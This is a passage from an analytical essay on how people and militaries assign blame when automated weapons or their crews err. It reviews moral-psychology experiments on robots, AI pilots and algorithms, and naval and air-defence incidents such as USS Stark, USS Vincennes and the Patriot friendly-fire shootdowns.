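| | Weight of a death from a missile | Weight of a death from the gun | *r* with the gap | *r* if the law added 0.2 for the gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
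| Quiet year | 0.2 legal + 0.3 other = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| After a warning | 0.2 legal + 0.6 other = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the quiet year, an official would switch on a gun that prevents 1.5 deaths for each one it causes, but would refuse to if the law closed the gap. Closing the gap would then lead to more deaths, because legal immunity had been offsetting the official's excessive fear of blame for the gun's mistakes. After a warning, the same official would switch on a gun that prevents only 0.6 deaths for each one it causes. In that case, closing the gap would save lives because the official would leave the gun off.

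## Whom do people blame when a machine errs or fails to act?

The blame weights in the last table were invented, but psychologists have measured some real ones. They give people a story in which a machine or a person makes a decision and somebody gets hurt, then ask how much blame each deserves. Most of the stories are about trains, cars or courtrooms, but a few are about air strikes. The results help to show whether people hold a machine to the same standard as a sailor, and whether an official who hands a decision to a machine escapes some of the blame.

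### A runaway train in a coal mine

In 2015, Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues described a coal mine in which a train has lost its brakes. If it stays on course, four miners will die. Either a repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one miner. American participants blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for leaving it on course, as omission bias would predict, but they blamed the robot more for leaving it on course.

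A year later, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, tested whether the robot's appearance mattered. They ran three experiments with 1,997 participants and showed many of them a picture of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary AI system or a human. In the first experiment, participants blamed the mechanical robot more for not acting than for acting. They judged the AI system and the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, although the story was the same for both robots.

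The effect is inconsistent. It vanished when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner", which draws attention to the victim. The second and largest experiment did not reproduce it, since participants blamed even the mechanical robot more for acting than for not acting. In the third, the repairman or robot had to drop a heavy cart onto the tracks to slow the train, and the effect returned only weakly (*p* = 0.08 among participants who saw pictures).

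Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, gave 503 people in Japan the story about the switch. They then gave 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States a version in which stopping the train sends one miner to his death. In this second experiment, participants blamed the robot and the human about equally for acting (42.4 and 41.2 points). They gave the robot 23.7 points of blame for not acting and the human 14.3.

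People blamed the robot more than the human for standing by, but they still blamed the robot much more for acting than for standing by. This result is weaker than the one from 2015. The gap between robot and human was not statistically significant among the Americans alone, though their group was smaller and some earlier American studies had found a clear gap. The gap was largest among participants who had said beforehand that acting was permissible. In both countries, those participants gave the robot nearly 17 points more blame than the human for doing nothing.

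These scores give rough values of *r*, the blame for a death the decision maker causes relative to one they fail to prevent. Acting kills one person and not acting lets four die, so if blame is proportional to deaths, *r* is four times the ratio of the blame score for acting to the score for not acting.

| Experiment | Decision maker | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
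| Malle and Scheutz, switch, US | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 | 6.9 |
| | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 | 3.1 |
| Malle and Scheutz, cart, US | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 | 6.2 |
| | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 | 3.5 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | Human | 38.3 | 22.0 | 7.0 |
| | Robot | 36.3 | 30.4 | 4.8 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, cart, Japan and US | Human | 41.2 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| | Robot | 42.4 | 23.7 | 7.2 |

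In each pair, *r* is 31% to 56% lower for the robot. Acting saves four people for each one it kills, so somebody who cared only about avoiding blame would act if *r* were below 4. It is below 4 only for the mechanical robots in the American experiments.

The table leaves out the experiment that failed to reproduce the effect, so the pattern looks more consistent than it is. In that experiment, the extra blame for acting was 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot, a difference in the same direction but well within the range of chance. The values of *r* are also crude, because participants judged the whole decision, including the lives it saved, rather than each death separately.

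If people judge guns as they judged these robots, they will blame an automatic gun more than a crew for missing the same missile, but blame both about equally for hitting an airliner. This counts slightly against automatic mode, though the effect would be small if the gun missed far less often than the crew. It also gives designers a reason to make the gun quicker to fire than a sailor. A Phalanx looks mechanical, but people may judge software that picks out targets on a screen more like the AI system, which they judged much as they judged a human.

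### A pilot, a drone and an AI

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, used a military dilemma adapted from the film *Eye in the Sky*. This dilemma is much closer to a captain's than the miners' story, which has no enemy and gives the repairman no orders to follow. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on them, but the blast would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile, which risks killing the child, or cancels the strike, which risks letting the terrorists kill.

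Most participants thought the decision maker should launch the strike. Support was about 83% for the pilot, 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone. Participants also blamed decision makers more for cancelling than for launching, the opposite of what omission bias would predict. One possible reason is that the child's death was only a risk, while the bombing was imminent. Another is that cancelling a strike that commanders have already approved looks like an act in itself.

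In the first of the three studies, few of the 720 participants called either decision morally wrong, but the participants judged the pilot differently from the machines.

| Decision maker | Said cancelling was wrong | Said launching was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| AI or drone | 20% | 28% |

Blame followed a similar pattern. Participants blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling (*d* = 0.28) and less than the machines for launching (*d* = 0.16). After the researchers adjusted for how harshly participants judged each decision and each decision maker overall, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines received 7.2 points less. Blame did not differ between the drone and the AI. A second study of 549 participants, which compared the pilot only with the AI, found the same pattern with a gap of 9.6 points.

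This reverses the result from the coal mine, where people blamed the human less than the robot for not acting. Malle and colleagues considered whether people think a human has a stronger duty to stop terrorists, but the nearly identical support for launching rules that out. They prefer an explanation based on the chain of command. A pilot who launches is carrying out an approved decision, which partly excuses the risk to the child, while a pilot who cancels is going against that decision. People seem not to think of a machine as a subordinate in the same way, so they excuse it less for launching and blame it less for disobeying.

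The third study tested this explanation by changing how independent each decision maker seemed. When the researchers removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, the difference between drone and pilot shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In another version, the pilot checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide. The pilot's extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, although this drop was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

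These results leave out many participants. In the first study, 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI said in some way that a machine can't be a moral agent, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Most of those excluded gave the machine little or no blame. After a real accident, people who think this way would presumably look for a human to blame.

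The most useful finding for a captain is that approval from superiors changes the blame. If the fleet's policy is automatic mode, a captain who switches the gun off and then loses sailors to a missile is in much the same position as the pilot who cancelled. If the policy is standby, a captain who leaves the gun on standby can say that superiors had approved it. Approval therefore strengthens the effect of the default, whether the default is automatic or standby.

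The captain's orders may reduce blame less for the gun than for a sailor. If so, a wrongful shot in automatic mode would attract somewhat more blame than the same shot by a sailor who had permission to fire, which counts against automation. A navy could perhaps reduce this difference by describing the gun as an instrument of the captain's orders, since removing one word seems to have had this effect for the drone.

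### Two drivers and a pedestrian

In practice, a machine and a person often share control. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied cars with a main driver and a second driver who can override the first. In some cars a human drives and a machine can step in, as in Toyota's "Guardian Angel" system. In others the machine drives and a human supervises, as in Tesla's Autopilot. Every story ends with the death of a pedestrian, which can happen in two ways:

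- In a wrong intervention, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian.
- In a missed intervention, the main driver heads towards the pedestrian and the second driver does nothing.

After a wrong intervention, only the driver who intervened has made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more. In the first study, the driver who swerved received about 63 points more blame than the one who had stayed on course. Whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine made no significant difference.

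When one driver erred and the other failed to intervene, both had made a mistake, but participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. For the same mistake as main driver, the machine received 57 points of blame if a human was supervising and 68 if another machine was. The machine's score combined blame for the car with blame for the company that made it. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they were not simply expecting less of the machine.

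A gun in automatic mode under a sailor's supervision resembles a car on Autopilot. If the gun fires at an airliner and the sailor doesn't stop it, both have failed, so people would probably shift some of the blame from the gun and its manufacturer to the sailor. If the sailor stops the gun from firing at a real missile, only the sailor has made a mistake and would take nearly all the blame. The sailor would be blamed in both cases, which roughly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

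Removing the human supervisor would expose the manufacturer to more blame. In the second study, a fully autonomous car and its maker received about 76 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian, compared with 60 when a human was supervising. The company that makes a ship's gun therefore has the same reason as a minister to want a sailor supervising it.

However, the extra blame for humans disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. People may be less inclined to single out the human when every option kills somebody. A sailor whose hesitation over an airliner could let a missile through might also escape the extra blame, at least if the inquiry accepted that the threat had been real.

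The nearest evidence for a gun in manual mode comes from medicine. In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues reported an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which American adults acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI had also missed it, this did not clearly protect the radiologist.

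A crew that ignores the computer's recommendation to fire and then loses sailors to the missile may similarly face more blame than a crew that had no computer. Officers who expect this have a reason to fire whenever the computer recommends it. The gun would remain in manual mode, but in practice the computer would make many of the decisions.

### Does delegation protect the person who delegates?

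In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) ran one of the few experiments in which blame cost people money. They asked 149 people at a German university to solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's bonus. The delegate was another participant in one version and an algorithm in the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could then raise or cut the pay of the person who had chosen for them by up to 40 units (€4).

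| When the answer was wrong | Average change in pay, human version | Average change in pay, machine version |
|---|---|---|
| It was the decision maker's own answer | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| It was the delegate's answer | +8.26 | +12.96 |

Participants were generous on average even after a failure. They were more generous if an algorithm had failed than if the decision maker had (*p* = 0.041), but not significantly more generous if a human delegate had failed. After a correct answer, delegation made no significant difference to their generosity in either version.

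However, there is only thin evidence that machines protect people better than human delegates do. The extra leniency was worth about 44 cents, and the conclusion rests on one gap being statistically significant and the other not. The published *p*-values imply a *p*-value of about 0.2 for the difference between the two gaps, so it could easily be chance. The decision makers also did not seem to expect any protection. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, not a significant difference. They mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

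Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, got a different result with a very different story. They tested Sparrow's example of the bombed soldiers on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the example, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI capable of making its own decisions.

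Participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot (*d* = 0.89) but still rated its moral responsibility above the scale's midpoint. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human (*d* = 0.65). The average rating for the general and the pilot together barely changed, as if responsibility had moved from the pilot to the general. This suggests that people hold somebody responsible even in a case that philosophers use to argue that nobody can be held responsible.

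Kneer and Christen nevertheless conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, because participants held the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. That comparison would matter to someone choosing between dropping the bombs and sending a machine to do it. But generals normally choose between sending a pilot and sending an AI, and participants judged the general more harshly for sending the AI.

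Government agencies may get more protection from blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Respondents blamed the authorities less when an AI had made or helped make the error than when humans had. They assigned more blame when they had information about how deserving the victims were, so the protection may be weaker when the public knows something about the people who died.

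Advice from a machine may also reduce the blame placed on individual decision makers. *the algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* describes tests in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. When a decision appeared biased, participants held the human less responsible if an AI had contributed to it. The reduction was about as large as when the advice came from another human.

### Organisations and judges who got no protection

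Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. They held an organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside company had. A navy that buys its gun's software from a contractor might therefore expect less blame for a wrongful shot than one that writes its own, even if the software is identical.

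Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, also found no protection from blame. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. The judge either decided alone or followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

In the first study, which pooled two American samples, participants blamed the judge about 9% more for following the algorithm than for making the same decision alone. They blamed the judge about 6% more for rejecting the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver. The source of the advice made no significant difference. The effects were small, and none was statistically significant in a second study of 1,423 people. Ozer and colleagues therefore claim only that there is no sign of the protection from blame that many legal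 scholars had expected, not that algorithms increase blame.

The second study offers a possible reason. Participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on personal judgement, and those who said so assigned more blame. A captain who says "the computer told me to fire" might get a similar response. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least.

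Officials may still expect protection from blame that the public will not give them. Ozer and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. The researcher attributed this to judges expecting part of the blame to fall on the algorithm if things went wrong. The court officials in Wisconsin who valued COMPAS partly for this reason seem to have expected the same. Even if such officials are wrong about the public, they could be right about their superiors, who may ask only whether they followed the procedure.

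### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the experiments compare.

| Experiment | Whom participants judged | Compared with | Blame when a machine was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Somebody who let an algorithm do a task | Somebody who did the task and failed | Lower |
| Kneer and Christen | A general who sent an AI pilot | A general who sent a human pilot | Higher |
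| Tao and colleagues | Government authorities, for an administrative error | The authorities, when humans made the error | Lower |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | A public organisation, for discrimination | An organisation whose staff discriminated | No lower |
| Ozer and colleagues | A judge who followed an algorithm | A judge who decided alone | Slightly higher, or no different |

One difference is how much of the decision the person delegated. In the German experiment, the algorithm's answer replaced the decision maker's, so the decision maker had not made the mistake, whereas the judge made the final decision and got it wrong. A captain who puts the gun in automatic mode is more like the participant who delegated, and one who keeps it in manual and follows the computer's recommendation is more like the judge. If that is right, delegating fully protects a captain from blame more than taking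 advice does.

Blame also depends on who would fire if the machine did not. Without automatic mode, a captain would have to order each shot personally, so the machine's mistakes replace the captain's own, and the captain may be blamed less by delegating. A minister would never fire the gun, and is choosing between a machine's mistakes and a crew's, as the general was choosing between two kinds of pilot. On that evidence, the minister would be blamed more for a wrongful shot by the machine than for one by the crew. Automation could therefore protect the captain from blame while exposing the minister to it, although the law, as described earlier, tends to do the reverse.

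This does not explain why the Chinese and Dutch results differ, because both experiments compared public bodies that used AI with ones that used people. National attitudes to government or the type of harm may be part of the reason. An administrative error can look like bad luck, but discrimination suggests that somebody should have checked for it. Results on discrimination also depend on what participants are asked. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*). People who are less outraged could still, like the Dutch participants, hold the organisation fully responsible.

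If a ship's gun destroys an airliner, the harm is probably among the more serious ones, which suggests the navy should not expect much leniency. None of these five experiments included an official who refused to use a machine and lost lives as a result. They can suggest how *w*(S) changes when a machine is involved, but they give no value for *w*(E), so *r* remains unknown.

### Public support for autonomous weapons

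Officials also have to consider what the public thinks of a weapon before anything goes wrong, because people who opposed it from the start will probably be less forgiving when it makes a mistake. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compares public support in nine countries for six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In every country, people supported the non-lethal uses more on average, and support fell as automation increased. The drop from systems with a human in the loop to fully autonomous ones was larger for lethal uses, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

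Average support for fully autonomous lethal force fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. People might support a gun that shoots down missiles even more. It uses force but isn't meant to kill anyone, so they may see it more as a shield than as a killer robot.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews several older surveys, which also found that a weapon's purpose affects support for it. In one American experiment from 2015, 61% supported autonomous weapons when the description said that they would protect American soldiers and were more effective than the alternatives. Support was 41% when the description said that they were for attack and no more effective. Because the descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, protection alone can't explain the gap. Support also rose if other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons. In another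 2015 survey, 71% of respondents wanted their own country to fight with remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated ones.

Public opposition seems to depend heavily on how often people expect the machine to hit the wrong target. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of the Peace Research Center Prague (PRCP) have studied this in a series of experiments. PRCP's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* describes their 2022 work on how a weapon's autonomy affects approval, ethical judgements and blame when a strike kills civilians. In 2023 they asked 999 Americans about a commander who could send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone against insurgents, and varied the risk that each would misidentify its target.

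In PRCP's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, participants at first preferred the remote-controlled drone, but opinion quickly shifted towards the autonomous one when they learned that it was less likely to misidentify a target. Reminding them about command responsibility, or about the argument that being killed by a machine is undignified, had little effect. The accountability gap may therefore trouble philosophers and lawyers more than the public.

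This is more encouraging for automation than the studies of self-driving cars, in which people wanted the machine to be considerably safer than a human driver. The difference may be that participants were choosing a weapon for a commander to use against insurgents, so their own lives did not depend on it. In the airbag experiments, too, people who chose for somebody else were more willing to accept the option with the lower total risk.

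Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later ran a preregistered experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information about targeting risks and described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to PRCP's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risks, but the type of enemy had no significant effect. Earlier experiments had often used terrorists as the enemy, which might have inflated support, but this result makes that less likely.

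A navy could use these findings to win support for an automatic gun, provided that the gun makes fewer mistakes than the crew. But in the version of the worked example where crews also make mistakes, the automatic gun hits the wrong target twice as often as the crew, yet halves total deaths because it stops many more missiles. People who hear only about the risk of hitting the wrong target would probably prefer the crew.

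## What happened to commanders who held fire, and to those who fired on the wrong target?

Experiments can only suggest how people would blame a captain, but there is some record of how superiors treated real commanders who made each kind of mistake. In five well-known cases, superiors punished the two commanders who lost sailors to a missile, but there is no public record of punishment for the three whose crews fired on the wrong aircraft. This is the opposite of what omission bias would predict, and it gives captains a reason to prefer automatic mode. However, the cases differ in other ways that could explain the punishments.

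### USS Stark, 1987

The frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, and its crew had little reason to fear Iraqi aircraft. Iraq was almost an ally of the United States, and its jets flew over American warships every day. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months, according to a U.S. Naval Institute account. They had struck 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. Commanders in the region worried more about mines and "political incidents", such as shooting down a friendly Iraqi plane.

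On the evening of 17 May, the crew knew about the jet that attacked them for more than an hour before it fired.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 pm | An American radar plane reports an Iraqi Mirage jet |
| 9:02 pm | The jet's radar locks on to the Stark for several seconds |
| 9:03 pm | A radar operator asks to warn the pilot; Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, in charge of the ship's weapons, says "No, wait" |
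| 9:05 pm | The jet turns towards the ship, but the crew doesn't notice |
| 9:07 pm | The jet fires its first missile |
| 9:08 pm | The crew radios the pilot and puts the Phalanx in standby; the jet fires again |
| 9:09 pm | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The Phalanx was off until the last minute or so, and it never got beyond standby. A sailor had also silenced the ship's alarm for incoming missiles because, he later said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. The captain made a similar trade-off when he kept the gun out of automatic mode.

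The missiles killed 37 sailors. Automatic mode alone might not have saved them. The missiles arrived near the edge of the gun's coverage, so the crew would also have had to turn the ship. Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012) reprints a report on the findings of a House of Representatives committee, which concluded that the crew could have made a hit less likely but could not have ruled one out.

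The Navy's own investigation, the Sharp Report, was harsher. It found that the rules of engagement (the orders on when a crew may use force) had allowed the Stark to defend itself before it was hit, and that its captain, Glenn Brindel, "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership". The American destroyer Coontz's response to an approaching Iraqi Mirage three days before the attack on the Stark supports this. The Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the aircraft, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. Both ships were in the Gulf under the same regional command, so fear of a political incident can't fully explain why the Stark's crew did so little.

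The Navy removed Brindel, Moncrief and the ship's second-in-command from their posts about a month after the attack. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, who faced charges of dereliction of duty. Admiral Frank Kelso, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, gave them letters of reprimand instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander, which cost him about $100,000 in expected retirement pay. Moncrief resigned after about eight years in the Navy, with no pension.

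The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed* lists Kelso's reasons for avoiding a court-martial: the Iraqi jet was the direct cause of the deaths, the attack came from an unlikely source, and both officers had led heroic efforts to save the ship. Moncrief received a medal for his part in fighting the fire. Kelso therefore regarded the attacker as the main cause, as the experiments on omissions might lead one to expect, but both officers still lost their careers.

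Brindel complained in the Los Angeles Times article *Probe Didn’t Go ‘High Enough’: Brindel* that the military had blamed him without examining his superiors' actions. His complaint was partly fair, because his superiors had encouraged caution in the Gulf. But they had not told him to leave his weapons unready, as the Coontz's response shows.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Just over a year later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar detected an aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military jets used. The crew mistook the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking fighter.

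Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that the USS Vincennes's Aegis system of radars and computers was not to blame for the shooting down of an Iranian airliner. Sailors under the stress of battle misread the system's data and gave false information to the captain, Will Rogers, who ordered the launch of the two missiles that killed the 290 people on the plane. The crew therefore made a mistake in using an automated system, and this was not strictly a failure of the system itself.

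The first official account made the crew's decision look more reasonable than it was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Crowe still defended Rogers after these findings. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he said it was "only prudent" to assume the aircraft was connected with the gunboats, and he blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

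Nobody on the Vincennes was punished. Fogarty's panel had recommended a letter of censure for Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who coordinated the ship's anti-aircraft systems. The Navy did not count the letter as punitive because it would have stayed out of his personnel file. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn in a memo included in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He explained that with so much publicity there was "no such thing as a non-punitive letter" (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*), so the prospect of public blame made the official penalty lighter.

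Rogers remained in command of the Vincennes until 1989, later received the Legion of Merit for his service as its captain, and retired in 1991.

Trainor (1988), a military correspondent for the New York Times, wrote that Carlucci had shown he would bend the Navy's strict rules of accountability for a captain who did what seemed necessary to defend his ship. Under the rules of engagement in the Gulf, the safety of the ship and crew came before everything else, including the protection of neutral shipping, and captains were promised their superiors' support. Under the blame-weight rule, captains could therefore expect a low *w*(S) if they fired in self-defence. Many naval officers told Trainor they sympathised with Rogers and would probably have done the same, but were uneasy about absolving him.

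### Did the first case influence the second?

The day after the Vincennes destroyed the airliner, Brindel said that the attack on the Stark had "probably contributed" to Rogers's decision. He explained his own restraint in a similar way. In about 1985, he said, an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and the Navy had drilled this near miss into every commander in the Gulf.

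If Brindel was right, each mistake made the next captain more likely to make the opposite one. But the Navy could not immediately confirm the near miss, and Brindel had good reason to present his failure as the result of his instructions. He also couldn't know what Rogers had been thinking.

The contrast in orders is better evidence. The Stark's crew had heard a great deal about avoiding political incidents, while Rogers had been assured that the safety of his ship came first. He would also have known what had happened to Brindel. This probably had some influence on him, but he may have fired without that influence, since he was already in a gun battle and his crew had told him that a fighter was attacking.

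### INS Hanit, 2006

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Israeli corvette Hanit was enforcing a blockade about ten miles off the Lebanese coast. Hezbollah fired a C-802 anti-ship missile at it from the shore, killing four sailors. Israel's navy had considered such an attack unrealistic, and most of the crew were at dinner.

The ship carried several defences, but none was ready to fire. According to *Israel Navy Faults Humans, Not Technology, for Ship Attack* (Opall-Rome, 2007), the crew had deactivated the Barak interceptor missiles, and the Phalanx and decoy launchers were on standby.

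Accounts of why the ship's automatic interception system was off changed over time. The day after the attack, a naval officer told reporters that the navy had not activated it because many Israeli aircraft were flying in the area (Greenberg, *Inquiry*). The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) similarly wrote that the captain had "apparently" turned off some systems because of the air activity.

A later inquiry under Nir Maor, a reserve officer, put more weight on complacency. It found that a junior officer had switched off some of the defences about an hour before the attack without telling the captain, according to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. The navy's commander, David Ben Ba'ashat, said the officer did this because the navy saw no missile threat. But one officer had raised the possibility in 2003, and another raised it on the morning of the attack.

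A bad estimate of the threat and a bias against own-system failures could both explain why the Hanit's interception system was off. Navy sources said early on that they would have switched it on if they had known about the missiles. Someone who thinks an attack is almost impossible may turn off an automatic defence without giving extra weight to deaths caused by the system. The Hanit is therefore clearer evidence of a bad threat estimate than of the bias.

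It is also unclear whether the defences would have saved the sailors. Opall-Rome reports that the Barak system was in perfect condition to intercept the missile. Ben Ba'ashat argued that the missile would have hit anyway, because two other ships had detected it and taken it for an Israeli aircraft. He had an interest in saying so, but the confusion he described also shows why the choice was hard. A defence in automatic mode might have fired without waiting for the crew to recognise the missile, but that would also have endangered Israeli jets returning from Lebanon.

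Maor's committee at first recommended no sanctions. The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was dissatisfied with its findings and asked for more work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack*. He later reprimanded the head of naval intelligence, the commander of the fleet's Sa'ar 5 warships and the Hanit's captain, according to Katz's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*. The captain's next assignment could not be a combat post. The navy also removed from his post the junior officer who had turned off the Barak system, and barred him from serving on ships. Nobody had to leave the military.

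These penalties were much lighter than those after the attack on the Stark, and some Israeli officers thought they were too light. Greenberg's *Officers reprimanded over Hanit vessel incident* quotes a senior officer as saying that the navy's leaders had escaped "without a scratch". One dead sailor's mother was content that there had been an investigation and did not want to argue about the punishments.

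### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main purpose was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in two incidents.

The first victims were the pilot and navigator of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Its programmers had based the criteria on missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The aircraft should have automatically sent a signal identifying it as friendly, but its transmitter had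 a fault that the crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the identification signals, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot crew then had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

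People launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so the Patriot was closer to a Phalanx in manual mode than to one in automatic. But a person with a minute to decide and instructions to trust the computer may not add much protection. An Army general asked researchers to investigate Patriot crews partly because he worried about their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

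The second incident killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 the system had classified as a ballistic missile. In a third, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy battery.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described the Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic". This suited heavy missile attacks, but the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in about 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If a computer mistook just 1 in 10,000 of those sorties for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its targets would be friendly aircraft.

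The board also judged the missile defence "a substantial success", because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. If the missiles would otherwise have killed more than three people, the Patriots saved more coalition lives than they took. That wouldn't justify the automatic procedure, because crews with more control might have stopped the same missiles without hitting the two aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, so its findings count against this degree of automation in skies full of friendly aircraft.

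US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It is less clear whether anyone was disciplined over the F/A-18. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, did not want anyone punished. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he told reporters, according to a report reprinted with Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). His experience as a pilot probably made him more forgiving than betrayal aversion might lead one to expect from the family of a man killed by his own side.

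### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was escorting in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet, and nobody died. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and American aircraft had struck Houthi targets that evening.

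The investigation, which the Navy published in December 2025, found that the crew had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Air Force Times describes several equipment problems that contributed to the error. The network that shares aircraft positions was down for about three hours earlier that evening, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. The crew wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators also found that the captain, Justin Hodges, had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

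Unlike the Patriot crew, the Gettysburg's sailors could not blame a computer program with overly broad criteria. Poor data made their task harder, but they classified the jets as unknown and fired on them. More automation would not obviously have helped, since a computer given the same poor data might have made the same mistake.

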